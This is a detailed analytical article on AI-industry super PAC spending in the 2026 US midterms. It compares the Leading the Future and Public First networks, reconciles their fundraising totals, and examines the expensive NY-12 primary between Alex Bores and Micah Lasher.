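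The timing of the gifts suggests they were meant to help Bores in the New York primary. Five of them, totaling $2.4 million, arrived between 8 and 11 June. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that Public First transferred $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC on 12 June. That PAC was supporting Bores in the primary, which was 11 days away.

Some wealthy people who cared about AI safety began funding campaigns in response to Leading the Future. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave Public First $500,000. He told Transformer that he wanted to counteract as much of the industry's political spending as he could, and that "The OpenAI/a16z PAC motivated me in particular" (he meant Leading the Future; a16z is Andreessen Horowitz).

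### Close contests and likely winners

The two networks chose very different races in the first primaries of 2026. In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican committee, American Mission, spent $747,550 supporting Chris Gober and $511,025 supporting Jessica Steinmann. Trump had endorsed both, and in early March both won more than half the vote, which Texas requires to avoid a run-off between the top two candidates. In North Carolina, American Mission bought $509,067 of ads for Laurie Buckhout, who won by five points.

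Public First's three candidates in Texas, Allred, Mealer and Carlos De La Cruz, all went to run-offs. In North Carolina, Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $1.62 million on Valerie Foushee, a sitting House Democrat who narrowly won. Veronica Irwin, who made this comparison for Transformer, concluded that Public First was picking candidates it liked and helping them win, while Leading the Future was "claiming sure-fire winners as its own". This may be a little unfair to Leading the Future, since a five-point win is not a landslide, and seven races are too few to prove much. But her conclusion fits what Fairshake did for crypto in 2024.

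Which approach is better depends on whether campaign support changes how members of Congress vote. If $1.5 million raises a candidate's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent, a group that funds ten such races gains one extra ally, on average, for $15 million. Spending $500,000 on a candidate who already has a 95 per cent chance can add at most five points, but it nearly always helps elect a new member who has reason to be grateful. The second approach is far cheaper if gratitude changes votes. If members mostly vote as they already believe, it achieves very little, and a group with few allies in Congress does better to support candidates who agree with it. Public First also gave up the easy victories that had made Fairshake look powerful, and it risked a string of defeats that would make its promise of protection look weak.

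### Guardrails Alliance and the other committees

Committees on the pro-safeguards side had spent $44.4 million by 6 November 2026, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Public First's committees spent about $26 million of that. Much of the rest came from groups that share some of Public First's aims but not its politics.

Guardrails Alliance is a super PAC that two progressive organizers, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched in June 2026. According to Blavity, Thomas told the *New York Times* that people could still stop an "autocratic takeover" by the Trump administration and the tech sector. The group's money comes from tech employees, labor unions and parents. The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026) reported that it had $5 million at launch, but the group had reported only about $742,000 in receipts by the end of June. It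 hoped to raise $15 million for the 2026 elections.

The committee became known mainly for its donors at OpenAI. *WIRED* found that seven current employees gave it more than $215,000, even though their company's president was one of the main donors to Leading the Future. One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of that, and three others gave $5,000 each, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Cerón Uribe said that four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that hold private companies accountable.

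Guardrails Alliance mostly campaigns against candidates. In October it announced $1.2 million in ads against three House candidates whom Leading the Future had backed (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). They were two Republicans, Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona, and one Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of California, who faced a challenger from the left. The same day, a related group, Guardrails Action, warned politicians in a letter that they would meet "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*).

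This turns Leading the Future's own method against it by discouraging candidates from accepting its help. Candidates can't stop a super PAC from spending money on them, but they can publicly reject its support. If enough of them thought that $500,000 in friendly ads would lead to $500,000 in hostile ones, Leading the Future would have trouble finding candidates who wanted its support.

Three other committees matter:

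- Tomorrow Together worked against six Republicans in Congress, including Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, leads it with Karthik Ganapathy. Gage groups it with Guardrails Alliance as "AI Populists", who worry more about who controls AI than about the technology itself and want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry.
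- You Can Push Back spent $3.3 million supporting Bores, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), a report by NPR. Its founder, Chris Larsen, also co-founded Ripple, one of the main corporate donors to Fairshake.
- Dream NYC spent about $2.5 million on Bores. Its donors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street, and Cerón Uribe gave it another $200,000.

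These groups' strategies partly conflict. Public First needs Republican support because a federal safety law would need votes from both parties. But Tomorrow Together spent its money trying to defeat Republicans, and Guardrails Alliance mostly did the same. A Republican senator who might support an AI safety bill could reasonably wonder whether doing so would earn him any goodwill from those two groups.

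### Is Anthropic buying rules that suit its business?

Critics say Public First serves Anthropic's commercial interests. Citation Needed's *Public First* reports the charge without naming the critics, but Molly White told NPR that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". *Reason* similarly objects to state AI laws on libertarian grounds, arguing that they protect big companies like Anthropic from smaller competitors.

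Anthropic has a lot at stake. It competes with OpenAI for customers, staff and investment, and in the summer of 2026 both companies were planning to go public later that year. Anthropic more than quadrupled its federal lobbying spending to $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI spent $1.02 million, according to Issue One figures reported by WYSU. A company that already writes safety frameworks and tests its models would also pay less to comply with a law requiring both than a rival that does neither.

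Anthropic denied in its first announcement that the policies were for its own benefit, writing that "effective AI governance means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It also denied trying to hold back smaller developers, saying that transparency rules should apply only to companies building the most powerful models.

The reply is convincing about start-ups, which fall below the revenue thresholds in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. The laws don't give Anthropic much of an edge over OpenAI either. In March 2026, according to Transformer, OpenAI's revenue was running at $25 billion a year and Anthropic's at $19 billion. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than either company takes in every half hour.

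It is much less convincing about China. Anthropic wants tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and in July it added measures against "distillation attacks", in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a better one without permission. These policies may well be good for national security, but they would also hamper Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the claim that its agenda brings it no benefit as a developer can't be right.

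The proposal to let governments block dangerous models is harder to explain as self-interest. Anthropic builds some of the most capable models, so it would be among the first companies affected. If it only wanted an advantage over its rivals, it would be much safer to ask for a disclosure law that it already satisfies. Self-interest could still play a part, since Anthropic already holds back some of its models and may have less to lose than its rivals. It may also risk little by asking for a law that Congress is unlikely to pass soon.

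The individual donors also offer some evidence of motive. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who donate to support stricter rules on their own employers are not doing it to help Anthropic's sales. But they have given far less than Anthropic's staff, who may believe everything they say about AI risk and also own shares in the company. Most of the money comes from undisclosed donors. When Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, $20 million of that had come from Anthropic. The rest could have come from people with no stake in Anthropic or from its founders and employees, and the nonprofit does not have to say which.

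## How much money was there, and how much of it can be traced?

Leading the Future said in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. Public First Action put its total at more than $80 million by June. FEC filings account for only part of each total. They show about $76 million from outside donors reaching Leading the Future's super PACs and about $30 million reaching Public First's. Leading the Future spent $37.6 million on independent expenditures in federal races, and Public First spent $26.4 million.

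News reports use these numbers to describe the size of the networks, but they measure different things. A pledge is money a donor has promised. The total a group says it has "raised" may include pledges and gifts to its nonprofit, and nobody outside the group can check it. Receipts are money a super PAC has reported taking in. Independent expenditures leave out money the super PAC spent on staff and lawyers, passed to other groups or kept in the bank.

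| Date | Network | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Leading the Future | $100 million | Backing announced at launch |
| November 2025 | Public First | $50 million | Pledged for supporting candidates |
| 31 December 2025 | Leading the Future | $125 million | Announced as raised, including nonprofits |
| 31 December 2025 | Leading the Future | $50.8 million | Outside gifts in the super PACs' filings |
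| April 2026 | Leading the Future | Over $140 million | Announced as raised, including nonprofits |
| June 2026 | Public First | Over $80 million | Announced as raised by the nonprofit |
| 30 September 2026 | Public First | About $30 million | Super PAC receipts, without transfers among the super PACs |
| Mid-October 2026 | Leading the Future | About $76 million | Outside gifts in the super PACs' filings |
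| 1 December 2026 | Leading the Future | $37.6 million | Independent expenditures, 50 races |
| 1 December 2026 | Public First | $26.4 million | Independent expenditures |

### Leading the Future's $125 million

Leading the Future told NOTUS (2026) that its super PACs and nonprofits had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million left at the end of the year. The super PACs' filings show that they raised $50.8 million and had $49.6 million left, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026).

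Gifts to the nonprofit could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. If the network raised $125 million and had $70 million left, it had spent $55 million. The super PACs had spent less than $2 million, so the nonprofits would have had to spend more than $53 million in under five months. Build American AI, the network's known nonprofit, had planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring. More likely, donors had promised some of the $125 million but not yet paid it.

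By April, the announced total had grown by about $15 million, but the lead super PAC alone had taken in $25 million in new gifts that quarter, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Some of that $25 million was probably already included in the earlier total of $125 million.

The correct total in the FEC's records for the lead committee, Leading the Future, is $75.1 million. Some sources give it as $125 million, including *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) and a complaint to the FEC by Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group. The complaint lists $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz, $25 million each from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and the Brockmans, and $100,000 from Perplexity. This counts $50 million twice, because Leading the Future's filings list the same money once under the firm's name and again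 under its two founders' names. The double-counted total matches the announced $125 million only by coincidence.

Transfers between affiliates cause a similar problem. The FEC credits Think Big with $5.5 million in receipts for 2025 and American Mission with $5.25 million. The lead committee supplied $5 million of each total. Ron Conway gave Think Big the other $500,000, and American Mission's other $250,000 came from Lonsdale Enterprises, a company that Joe Lonsdale appears to control. Adding up the three committees' receipts produces about $61 million, roughly $10 million more than donors gave.

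Every transfer between committees that is counted as new money inflates the total. By mid-October 2026, the lead committee had supplied $24.5 million of the $25 million that Think Big had raised, according to Transformer's *Think Big*. Citation Needed's total of $80.8 million excludes most transfers but counts one $5 million transfer to Think Big as new money. Its earlier total of $75.8 million was more accurate.

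Some larger totals cover more groups. The Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* counted more than $237 million raised by 17 organisations by 12 June 2026. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) put gifts from AI companies and their leaders at over $180 million. If that total includes the $125 million from Campaign Legal Center's complaint, it is $50 million too high.

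### Public First's $80 million

Public First Action is a nonprofit, so public filings cannot confirm how much it raised. They show only what it gave to its super PACs. By Koltai's count, it had given them $24.3 million by the autumn, including $1 million to the Public First super PAC. The three super PACs also took in about $5.4 million from other sources, mostly employees of AI companies.

Excluding transfers between affiliates works for Leading the Future but understates how much Public First Action's network raised. Leading the Future's donors appear in its filings before the money moves to Think Big, so counting the transfer would count their gifts twice. Public First Action doesn't report its donors to the FEC, so its transfers are the first public record of the money. Citation Needed appears to leave out most of these transfers, since it reports that the network raised $12.9 million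 but spent $23.3 million.

Anthropic gave its second $20 million in July, after the $80 million announcement. If the $80 million didn't already include that gift, Public First Action had raised more than $100 million and passed less than a quarter of it to the super PACs. It may have spent the remaining $76 million or so on policy campaigns, lobbying and salaries, or still have it. Its tax return for 2026 should eventually show its total revenue, but the public version won't name the donors.

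How outmatched Public First looks depends on the measure. Leading the Future's super PACs took in about two and a half times as much as Public First's, but spent only 1.4 times as much on candidates. Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash in late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis for *The Intercept*. With allied committees included, Gage counts $44.4 million for the pro-safeguards side, more than Leading the Future's $37.6 million.

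### From donor to ad

If someone gives Public First Action a dollar to help elect Alex Bores, voters can find out who was paid for the resulting ad and how much it cost, but not who gave the dollar. Public First Action, a nonprofit, gives the dollar to Jobs and Democracy PAC, a super PAC, which reports the nonprofit as the source. The super PAC then pays a company to run the ad. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on 10 June, lists $212,520 for television ads and $209,269 for digital ads supporting Bores, both paid to Bryson Gillette, a company in Santa Barbara, California.

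About three quarters of the super PAC's money arrived this way. According to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, most of the rest came from the Public First super PAC, which names its donors but had taken $1 million from the nonprofit. FEC staff also questioned whether Jobs and Democracy PAC had filed some of its 48-hour spending reports on time, and the committee acknowledged the concern in its reply.

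On the other side, Leading the Future reports a dollar from Greg Brockman under his name, with the date. It gives the dollar to Think Big, and both committees report the transfer. Think Big then pays a company called Lantern Production Consultants for an ad against Bores. The filings don't trace the money past Lantern, so voters know whose money paid for the ad but not who made or placed it.

Donors to Leading the Future's network can also stay anonymous by giving to Build American AI instead of the super PACs. But the super PACs' filings do not list Build American AI as a significant donor, so its secret money seems to pay for ads about policy rather than ads about candidates, which Public First funds with secret money. Voters probably care most about who is paying to influence their vote, and Leading the Future has been more open about that than Public First, even though Public First campaigns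 for transparency.

One exception is Building the Future, which the network set up late in the campaign. By 1 December it had spent $2.51 million supporting Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, but its filings through September showed no receipts, according to Transformer's *Building the Future*. Citation Needed reports that the group has the same main donors as the rest of the network.

### The Delaware companies

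American Mission also pays almost all its money to one company, Summit Ridge Media Group. Bot Mutiny reports, citing an analysis by *The Intercept*, that by late October 2026 American Mission had paid Summit Ridge $17.4 million and Think Big had paid Lantern $21.3 million. The combined $38.7 million covered polling and consulting as well as ads.

According to Campaign Legal Center's complaint, filed on 5 May 2026, Lantern and Summit Ridge were both registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and use rented mailboxes in Nevada as their addresses. Neither has a website. Lantern's only known client is Think Big, and Summit Ridge's only known clients are American Mission and a Florida committee that Leading the Future funds. Yet the super PACs reported paying the two companies for nearly everything a campaign might need, including television ads, text messages and, in Lantern's case, polling and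 direct mail. The complaint argues that the companies merely pass the money on to the real vendors.

Federal law requires a political committee to name everyone it pays more than $200 in a year, but the committee doesn't usually have to name its vendors' subcontractors. In a 1983 opinion, the FEC told Walter Mondale's presidential campaign that it didn't have to name the subcontractors of a media company that was separate from the campaign, had negotiated its contract at arm's length and expected to have other clients. Lantern and Summit Ridge appear to fail the last of these tests. It is less clear whether they fail the others, because the complaint does not identify who owns or runs them.

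The FEC has enforced the rule before, against Woody Jenkins's 1996 Senate campaign in Louisiana, which paid for phone calls through its media company to hide its use of a firm linked to the white supremacist David Duke. But in 2022 three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint against MAGA PAC, partly because they thought the rule applied only when a company merely passed payments along. Under that interpretation, Think Big could defend itself by showing that Lantern managed the work.

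The vendors' names matter partly because of the ban on coordination, since nobody can check whether a super PAC and a candidate share a consultant without knowing who the consultants are. The secrecy may also have a less sinister reason. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that vendors may fear publicity for working against AI regulation, or may not want politicians to know they work for a group that helps both parties.

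Leading the Future did not answer *The Intercept*'s questions, but had earlier told *Wired* that its tactics were legal. The FEC has not ruled, and by October it had only two members, too few to enforce the law (CBS News, *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law*, 2026). On 1 December a Senate committee advanced two nominees on a party-line vote (Greenwood, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, 2026). The full Senate was due to vote on 7 December. If both are confirmed, the FEC will have the four members it needs to act, but opening an investigation takes four votes, so all four would have to agree.

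### Does Anthropic's ban on election spending make a difference?

Anthropic's ban on using its $40 million for elections keeps the company's own money out of the super PACs but does little to limit how much they can spend.

Suppose a nonprofit has $60 million from other donors and plans to spend half on elections and half on policy work. Anthropic then gives it $20 million for policy work only. The nonprofit can spend that gift on policy and move $20 million of its other money from policy to elections. It has obeyed the restriction, and its election budget has grown from $30 million to $50 million. The restriction would limit election spending only if the nonprofit wanted to spend more on elections than the $60 million it had from other donors.

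Public First Action seems to have had enough money from donors other than Anthropic to fund its super PACs, unless much of that money was still unpaid or came with restrictions of its own. By its own account, it had raised about $60 million from these donors by June, and by the end of September it had given its super PACs less than half that much.

The restricted gifts may even raise the legal limit on its election spending. A 501(c)(4) may not make elections its primary activity, which many nonprofits take to mean elections must be less than half of what they do. On that reading, a nonprofit that spends $30 million in total can put just under $15 million into elections. If it spends another $20 million on policy, the limit rises to just under $25 million.

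It is unknown whether Public First Action moved money in this way. It sent its super PACs $5.5 million between 17 and 24 February 2026, within two weeks of Anthropic's first announcement. The only earlier transfer on Citation Needed's list was $50,000. But Texas and North Carolina held their primaries in early March, so it had reason to send the money then anyway. Only the nonprofit's internal budgets from before and after the gift could settle the question.

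## What happened when both sides spent on one race, New York's 12th District?

Leading the Future and Public First both spent more on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District than on any other race in 2026. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act. Estimates of what groups that want stronger AI rules spent supporting him range from $18 million to $21 million. On 23 June Bores lost by four points to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law, so each side had some grounds to claim victory.

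### The first target

The district covers much of Manhattan, from the Upper West and Upper East Sides down to Chelsea and Gramercy. It is among the wealthiest and most Democratic in the country, according to Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) in *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*. Jerry Nadler, who had served in the House for more than 30 years, announced in September 2025 that he would retire. The winner of the Democratic primary was almost certain to take the seat, so many candidates entered.

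Bores, who represents part of the East Side in the state Assembly, joined the race in October. He has a master's degree in computer science and has worked at several tech companies. His best-known rivals were Lasher, an Assembly member from the West Side who had worked for Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul; Jack Schlossberg, a social media personality and grandson of John F. Kennedy; and George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican known for his attacks on Trump.

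On 17 November, Leading the Future announced that Bores would be its first target. Its leaders accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would hold the country back in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025). In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, Bores (2026) recalls that the group first promised to spend "millions" against him and three weeks later raised this to at least $10 million. The group ultimately spent slightly less than $10 million.

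Bores admits the news rattled him at first, but he quickly used it. In a reply that Common Dreams published, he said that if the group's backers were afraid of being regulated by people who understood their business, they were "telling on themselves". He told a workshop for journalists that he was just forwarding the group's statements to his constituents.

### The attack ads

Think Big, Leading the Future's committee for Democratic races, ran its first ad in December, while Hochul was deciding what to do with the RAISE Act. Scola (2026), in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning*, describes 42 seconds of ominous music and warnings that the law would "CRUSH innovation, cost New York jobs, and fail to keep people safe". The ad also tied Bores to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. Some of its members think AI could threaten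 humanity's survival. The ad mentioned a fundraiser for Hochul that Bores had co-hosted and some effective altruists had attended, then showed Sam Bankman-Fried in an orange jumpsuit. Bankman-Fried, a crypto executive, gave heavily to effective altruist causes before going to prison for fraud. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, said he wanted voters to see Bores as an outlier from a "doomer" world.

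The second ad came six weeks later and was about Palantir, a data company that works for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). It accused Bores of making hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE". The timing was good for Think Big because ICE raids and a killing by ICE agents in Minnesota were leading the news.

Bores worked at Palantir from 2014 to 2019 and helped lead its federal government business for nearly a year and a half. He says that he never worked on the ICE contract and that he quit because of it. Later press reports gave conflicting accounts of his departure, which he disputed. His campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter alleging false statements, but the committee didn't back down, according to City & State, a magazine about New York politics. The ad did not mention that Joe Lonsdale, a Leading the Future backer, co-founded Palantir.

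Think Big initially spent about $326,000 on the Palantir ad, nearly three times the $120,000 it had spent airing the one about AI. Vlasto told Scola that Palantir was a potent issue in a Democratic primary and that his group would run "the campaign that's most effective". Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, thought the ads were really meant for other legislators, the first to show them what had provoked Leading the Future and the second to show them how much it could hurt. These explanations are compatible, since an attack that didn't sway Manhattan's voters wouldn't have frightened legislators elsewhere.

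### The counter-attack

Jobs and Democracy PAC, Public First's committee for Democratic races, entered the race in mid-February with $450,000, a week after Anthropic announced its first gift to Public First Action. Its first ad was about the attack on Bores. It began, "Right-wing billionaires think they can buy this congressional seat," and presented him as the only candidate who had stood up to them.

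Two other committees, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC, joined in. Chris Larsen, the crypto billionaire behind You Can Push Back, is also an investor in Anthropic. He said his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats" to make examples of candidates who wanted regulation.

The running totals below come from Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026), Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* and *NY House District 12 Primary*, and Brown and colleagues. The final figure for spending against Bores is from Citation Needed.

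| Date in 2026 | Spent against Bores | Spent for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | $1.1 million | $450,000 |
| Early March | $1.95 million | $602,000 |
| Early June | $4.2 million | $5.5 million |
| 17 June | $7.6 million | Over $10 million |
| Final | $8.2 million | $18–21 million |

For the first few months, Bores was the underdog, with more than three dollars spent against him for every dollar spent in his favor. By the end, spending favored him by more than two to one.

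The AI groups together spent more than the $17.7 million that all eight candidates combined had raised by early June. About 108,000 people voted, so the groups spent roughly $270 per voter. The race was the second most expensive House primary in history.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic paid for the ads, though headlines often described the race as one company against the other. Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First, told Brown and colleagues that the group had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave anything. He called the race a fight between "two philosophical movements", both of which had wealthy supporters.

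### Why the totals differ

Estimates of what Jobs and Democracy PAC spent on Bores range from $12 million to $15 million. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* put the total at roughly $12 million a few days after the vote. Citation Needed listed $13.2 million in October, and Transformer listed $15.03 million on 1 December.

Timing probably accounts for much of the gap. Jobs and Democracy PAC reported in a 10 June filing that it had spent $3.9 million on the race so far, so it spent at least two thirds of its money in the last two weeks. A reporter adding up the filings just after the vote would have missed any that came in late. Timing is less likely to explain the difference between the two trackers, since both were counting months later. Super PACs report many ads twice, and the trackers may have handled the duplicates differently.

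The $15 million figure for Jobs and Democracy PAC's spending on Bores fits the other evidence best. You Can Push Back spent $3.3 million, Dream NYC about $2.5 million and Think Big $8.2 million. Adding $15 million brings the total to $29 million, which agrees with the "more than $29 million" that WYSU reported after the vote, while adding $12 million brings it to only $26 million. The committee's accounts also support the $15 million figure. It had paid out $20.1 million by the end of September, and its spending on all other candidates came to about $3.5 million. Spending $15 million on Bores would leave at least $1.6 million for staff, polling and other costs, while spending $12 million would leave at least $4.6 million, which seems a lot for a committee that mostly buys ads.

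By this count, Bores's supporters spent about $21 million. Politico's "more than $18 million" and the $19 million in Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) are probably a little low. Earlier reports were much further off. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), an earlier version of WYSU's story dated the day before the vote, put the total for both sides at just over $15 million, while The Verge (2026) reported $27.83 million a day later.

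### The polls and the result

Each network gave Transformer a poll in March, and each poll suggested that its sponsor's ads were working. Public First Action's poll had Bores first with 20 per cent, while Leading the Future's had him third with 11 per cent. A poll for Conway's campaign also had him at 11 per cent. Campaigns and super PACs choose which polls to release, so the most useful comparison is between two polls by the same firm.

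| Poll | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoen Cooperman, 4–9 February | 9% | 8% | 23% | 16% |
| Schoen Cooperman, 22–25 February (Leading the Future) | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% |
| Public Policy Polling, 26–27 February (Public First Action) | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| GQR, 25 February – 2 March (Conway) | 11% | 11% | 25% | 16% |
| Hart Research, 9–13 March | 19% | 14% | 22% | 10% |
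| Hart Research, 6–9 May | 21% | 20% | 17% | 10% |
| GQR, 12–14 May | 26% | 23% | 14% | 17% |
| Emerson College, 16–17 May | 20% | 22% | 11% | 10% |
| **Result, 23 June** | **34.9%** | **38.9%** | **10.9%** | **6.1%** |

By May the race had narrowed to Bores and Lasher, and pollsters disagreed about who was ahead. About a third of voters were still undecided in an Emerson poll.

Most of the local establishment backed Lasher. Nadler endorsed him on 9 February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* (2026), and Hochul endorsed him later. Rogelberg reports that Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor, supported him with $10 million. That was more than Leading the Future spent on the race, and nearly all of it must have gone to an independent group because of the limits on gifts to candidates. Much of organized labor supported Bores, including the New York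 State AFL-CIO, the state's main union federation.

Lasher beat Bores by 41,940 votes to 37,637. Bores would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters had chosen him instead. Lasher easily carried the Upper West Side and also won many precincts on the Upper East Side, where observers had expected Bores to do well. Bores did best in younger neighborhoods such as Kips Bay and Hudson Yards.

Money clearly wasn't enough by itself. Conway had raised $6.6 million by early June, more than any other candidate, and finished fifth.

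### Did the attack help Bores?

Bores's allies began saying that the attacks helped him before the effect could be measured. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) announced on the day Leading the Future named him as a target that the attacks "bolster Bores' reputation as AI safety champion". After the vote, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. He said the backlash "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat" (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*).

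The fight made Bores nationally famous. By May, The Verge was describing him as a once-obscure assemblyman whose enemies had turned him into the poster child for AI safety regulation. Donors affiliated with AI safety groups also gave him about $420,000 in the last quarter of 2025, and employees of the major AI labs gave another $364,000. The lab employees included people at OpenAI, who had given him $57,500 by early June.

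The outside money is stronger evidence. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, more than it spent on any other Democrat except Bores. It spent nine times as much on Bores, and it's hard to believe it would have done so if nobody had attacked him.

The polls support Calvin's argument less than they first appear to. The earliest published one dates from February, 11 weeks after Leading the Future named Bores, so no published poll shows his support beforehand. If the 9 per cent in that poll was accurate, the notoriety had done little for him by then. Public First Action's figure of 20 per cent fits the backlash theory much better, because it would put him among the leaders when his allies had hardly begun to spend.

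Lasher's rise is a bigger problem for the theory that AI super PACs helped Bores by making him famous. Bores and Lasher were tied at 11 per cent in GQR's first poll. By election day Bores had gained 24 points and Lasher 28, although no AI super PAC had made Lasher famous by attacking him. Schlossberg and Conway fell from a combined 41 per cent in that poll to 17 per cent in the final count. As they faded, Bores and Lasher were the obvious choices for their supporters, because they were the two Assembly members with endorsements and money.

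Bores also had advantages unrelated to Leading the Future. *Time* had put him on its list of the most influential people in AI in August 2025 because of the RAISE Act. As he pointed out to The Nation (2026), the only other elected officials on the list were two US senators. In a statement quoted in *AI spending reshapes race to replace* (2026), Leading the Future argued that his wealthy supporters "funded his campaign launch" and had planned to help him all along. That can't fully explain his support, since Larsen and Public First both said they were responding to Leading the Future. But some of the donations Bores received in late 2025 may well have come before 17 November, and many of the donors would probably have liked a politician who wrote an AI safety law anyway.

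The spending in support of Bores also opened him to criticism. Leading the Future called him the one candidate who was bought and paid for, and his rivals made similar attacks. "You're in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic," Schlossberg told him. Bores answered that the race was between people who wanted to regulate the powerful and people who didn't. That argument was harder to make against Lasher, who had also voted to regulate them.

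Nobody can know how Bores would have done without the attack, and very different combinations of effects could have produced the same result. Suppose he would have won 20 per cent of the vote without the ads or publicity, publicity from the attack added 8 points, friendly ads added 10 and hostile ads lost him 3. He would end up with 35 per cent, and the attack would have helped him. Now suppose he would have won 32 per cent anyway, publicity added 2 points, friendly ads added 7 and hostile ads lost him 6. He would still end up with 35 per cent, but the publicity and hostile ads together would have lost him 4 points, which was his margin of defeat. Even then, the attack would have helped him overall if the friendly ads would not have run without it.

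Whether the attack helped Bores depends heavily on whether the friendly ads count as part of its effect. They probably should, at least in large part, because much of the money came from people responding to Leading the Future. Most likely, the attack left Bores better off than if the group had ignored him, mainly because it brought him so much money. There is much less reason to think the hostile ads themselves won him votes. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the Bores campaign calling them "one of the most politically inept advertising campaigns in recent memory", but a campaign would be unlikely to tell potential donors that the ads were working.

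### Who won?

City & State (2026) listed OpenAI among the night's winners, along with Bloomberg, Lasher and the West Side of Manhattan. But in his victory speech, Lasher told the two big AI companies that had taken an interest in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres. Bores couldn't name a policy on which he and Lasher disagreed when a writer for *The New Yorker* asked him to.

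Leading the Future therefore defeated the author of the RAISE Act, but the seat went to another supporter of the act. The group no longer had much of a grievance against the law itself, since according to Brown and colleagues it had accepted the amended version that Hochul signed. It could still use the race to warn other politicians, but the warning was weaker than it seemed. Someone familiar with AI groups' spending had told Scola months earlier that the plan was to "defeat one of eight candidates and call it a victory". In a field with four serious contenders, any one of them was more likely to lose than win, and prediction markets already had Lasher well ahead in March.

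Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" for Public First but a "strategic victory" for AI safety, because it had shown how much money the movement could raise. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, told Politico, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." He told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to be able to say it had elected a vocal champion of AI regulation, but that it no longer could.

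In Carson's defense, he had said much the same a week before the vote, when he told Brown and colleagues that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "We win either way". But if Lasher was nearly as good, electing Bores instead was worth little in policy terms, and $15 million was an enormous amount to spend on it. The spending makes more sense as a way to keep Public First's promise that no politician who backed AI safeguards would stand alone. Public First kept that promise, although Bores lost.

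A week before the primary, Bores wrote that if attack ads could keep him out of Congress, "a chilling effect" would sweep through every statehouse and congressional office. After he lost, Calvin argued nearly the opposite, saying that Leading the Future had entered the race as a frightening force but that politicians no longer seemed particularly afraid of it. Bores was seeking donations and votes when he wrote, and Calvin was explaining a defeat, so neither claim deserves much weight without evidence of what other politicians did next.

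Leading the Future's election-night statement did not mention Bores and instead expressed support for "strong and smart guardrails" on AI. Calvin took this as a sign that the group knew it had not caused Bores's defeat. The group may also have seen no point in antagonizing Lasher, or in boasting to a public that mostly wants AI regulated. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to run another negative campaign on this scale, though Carson said he would welcome one.

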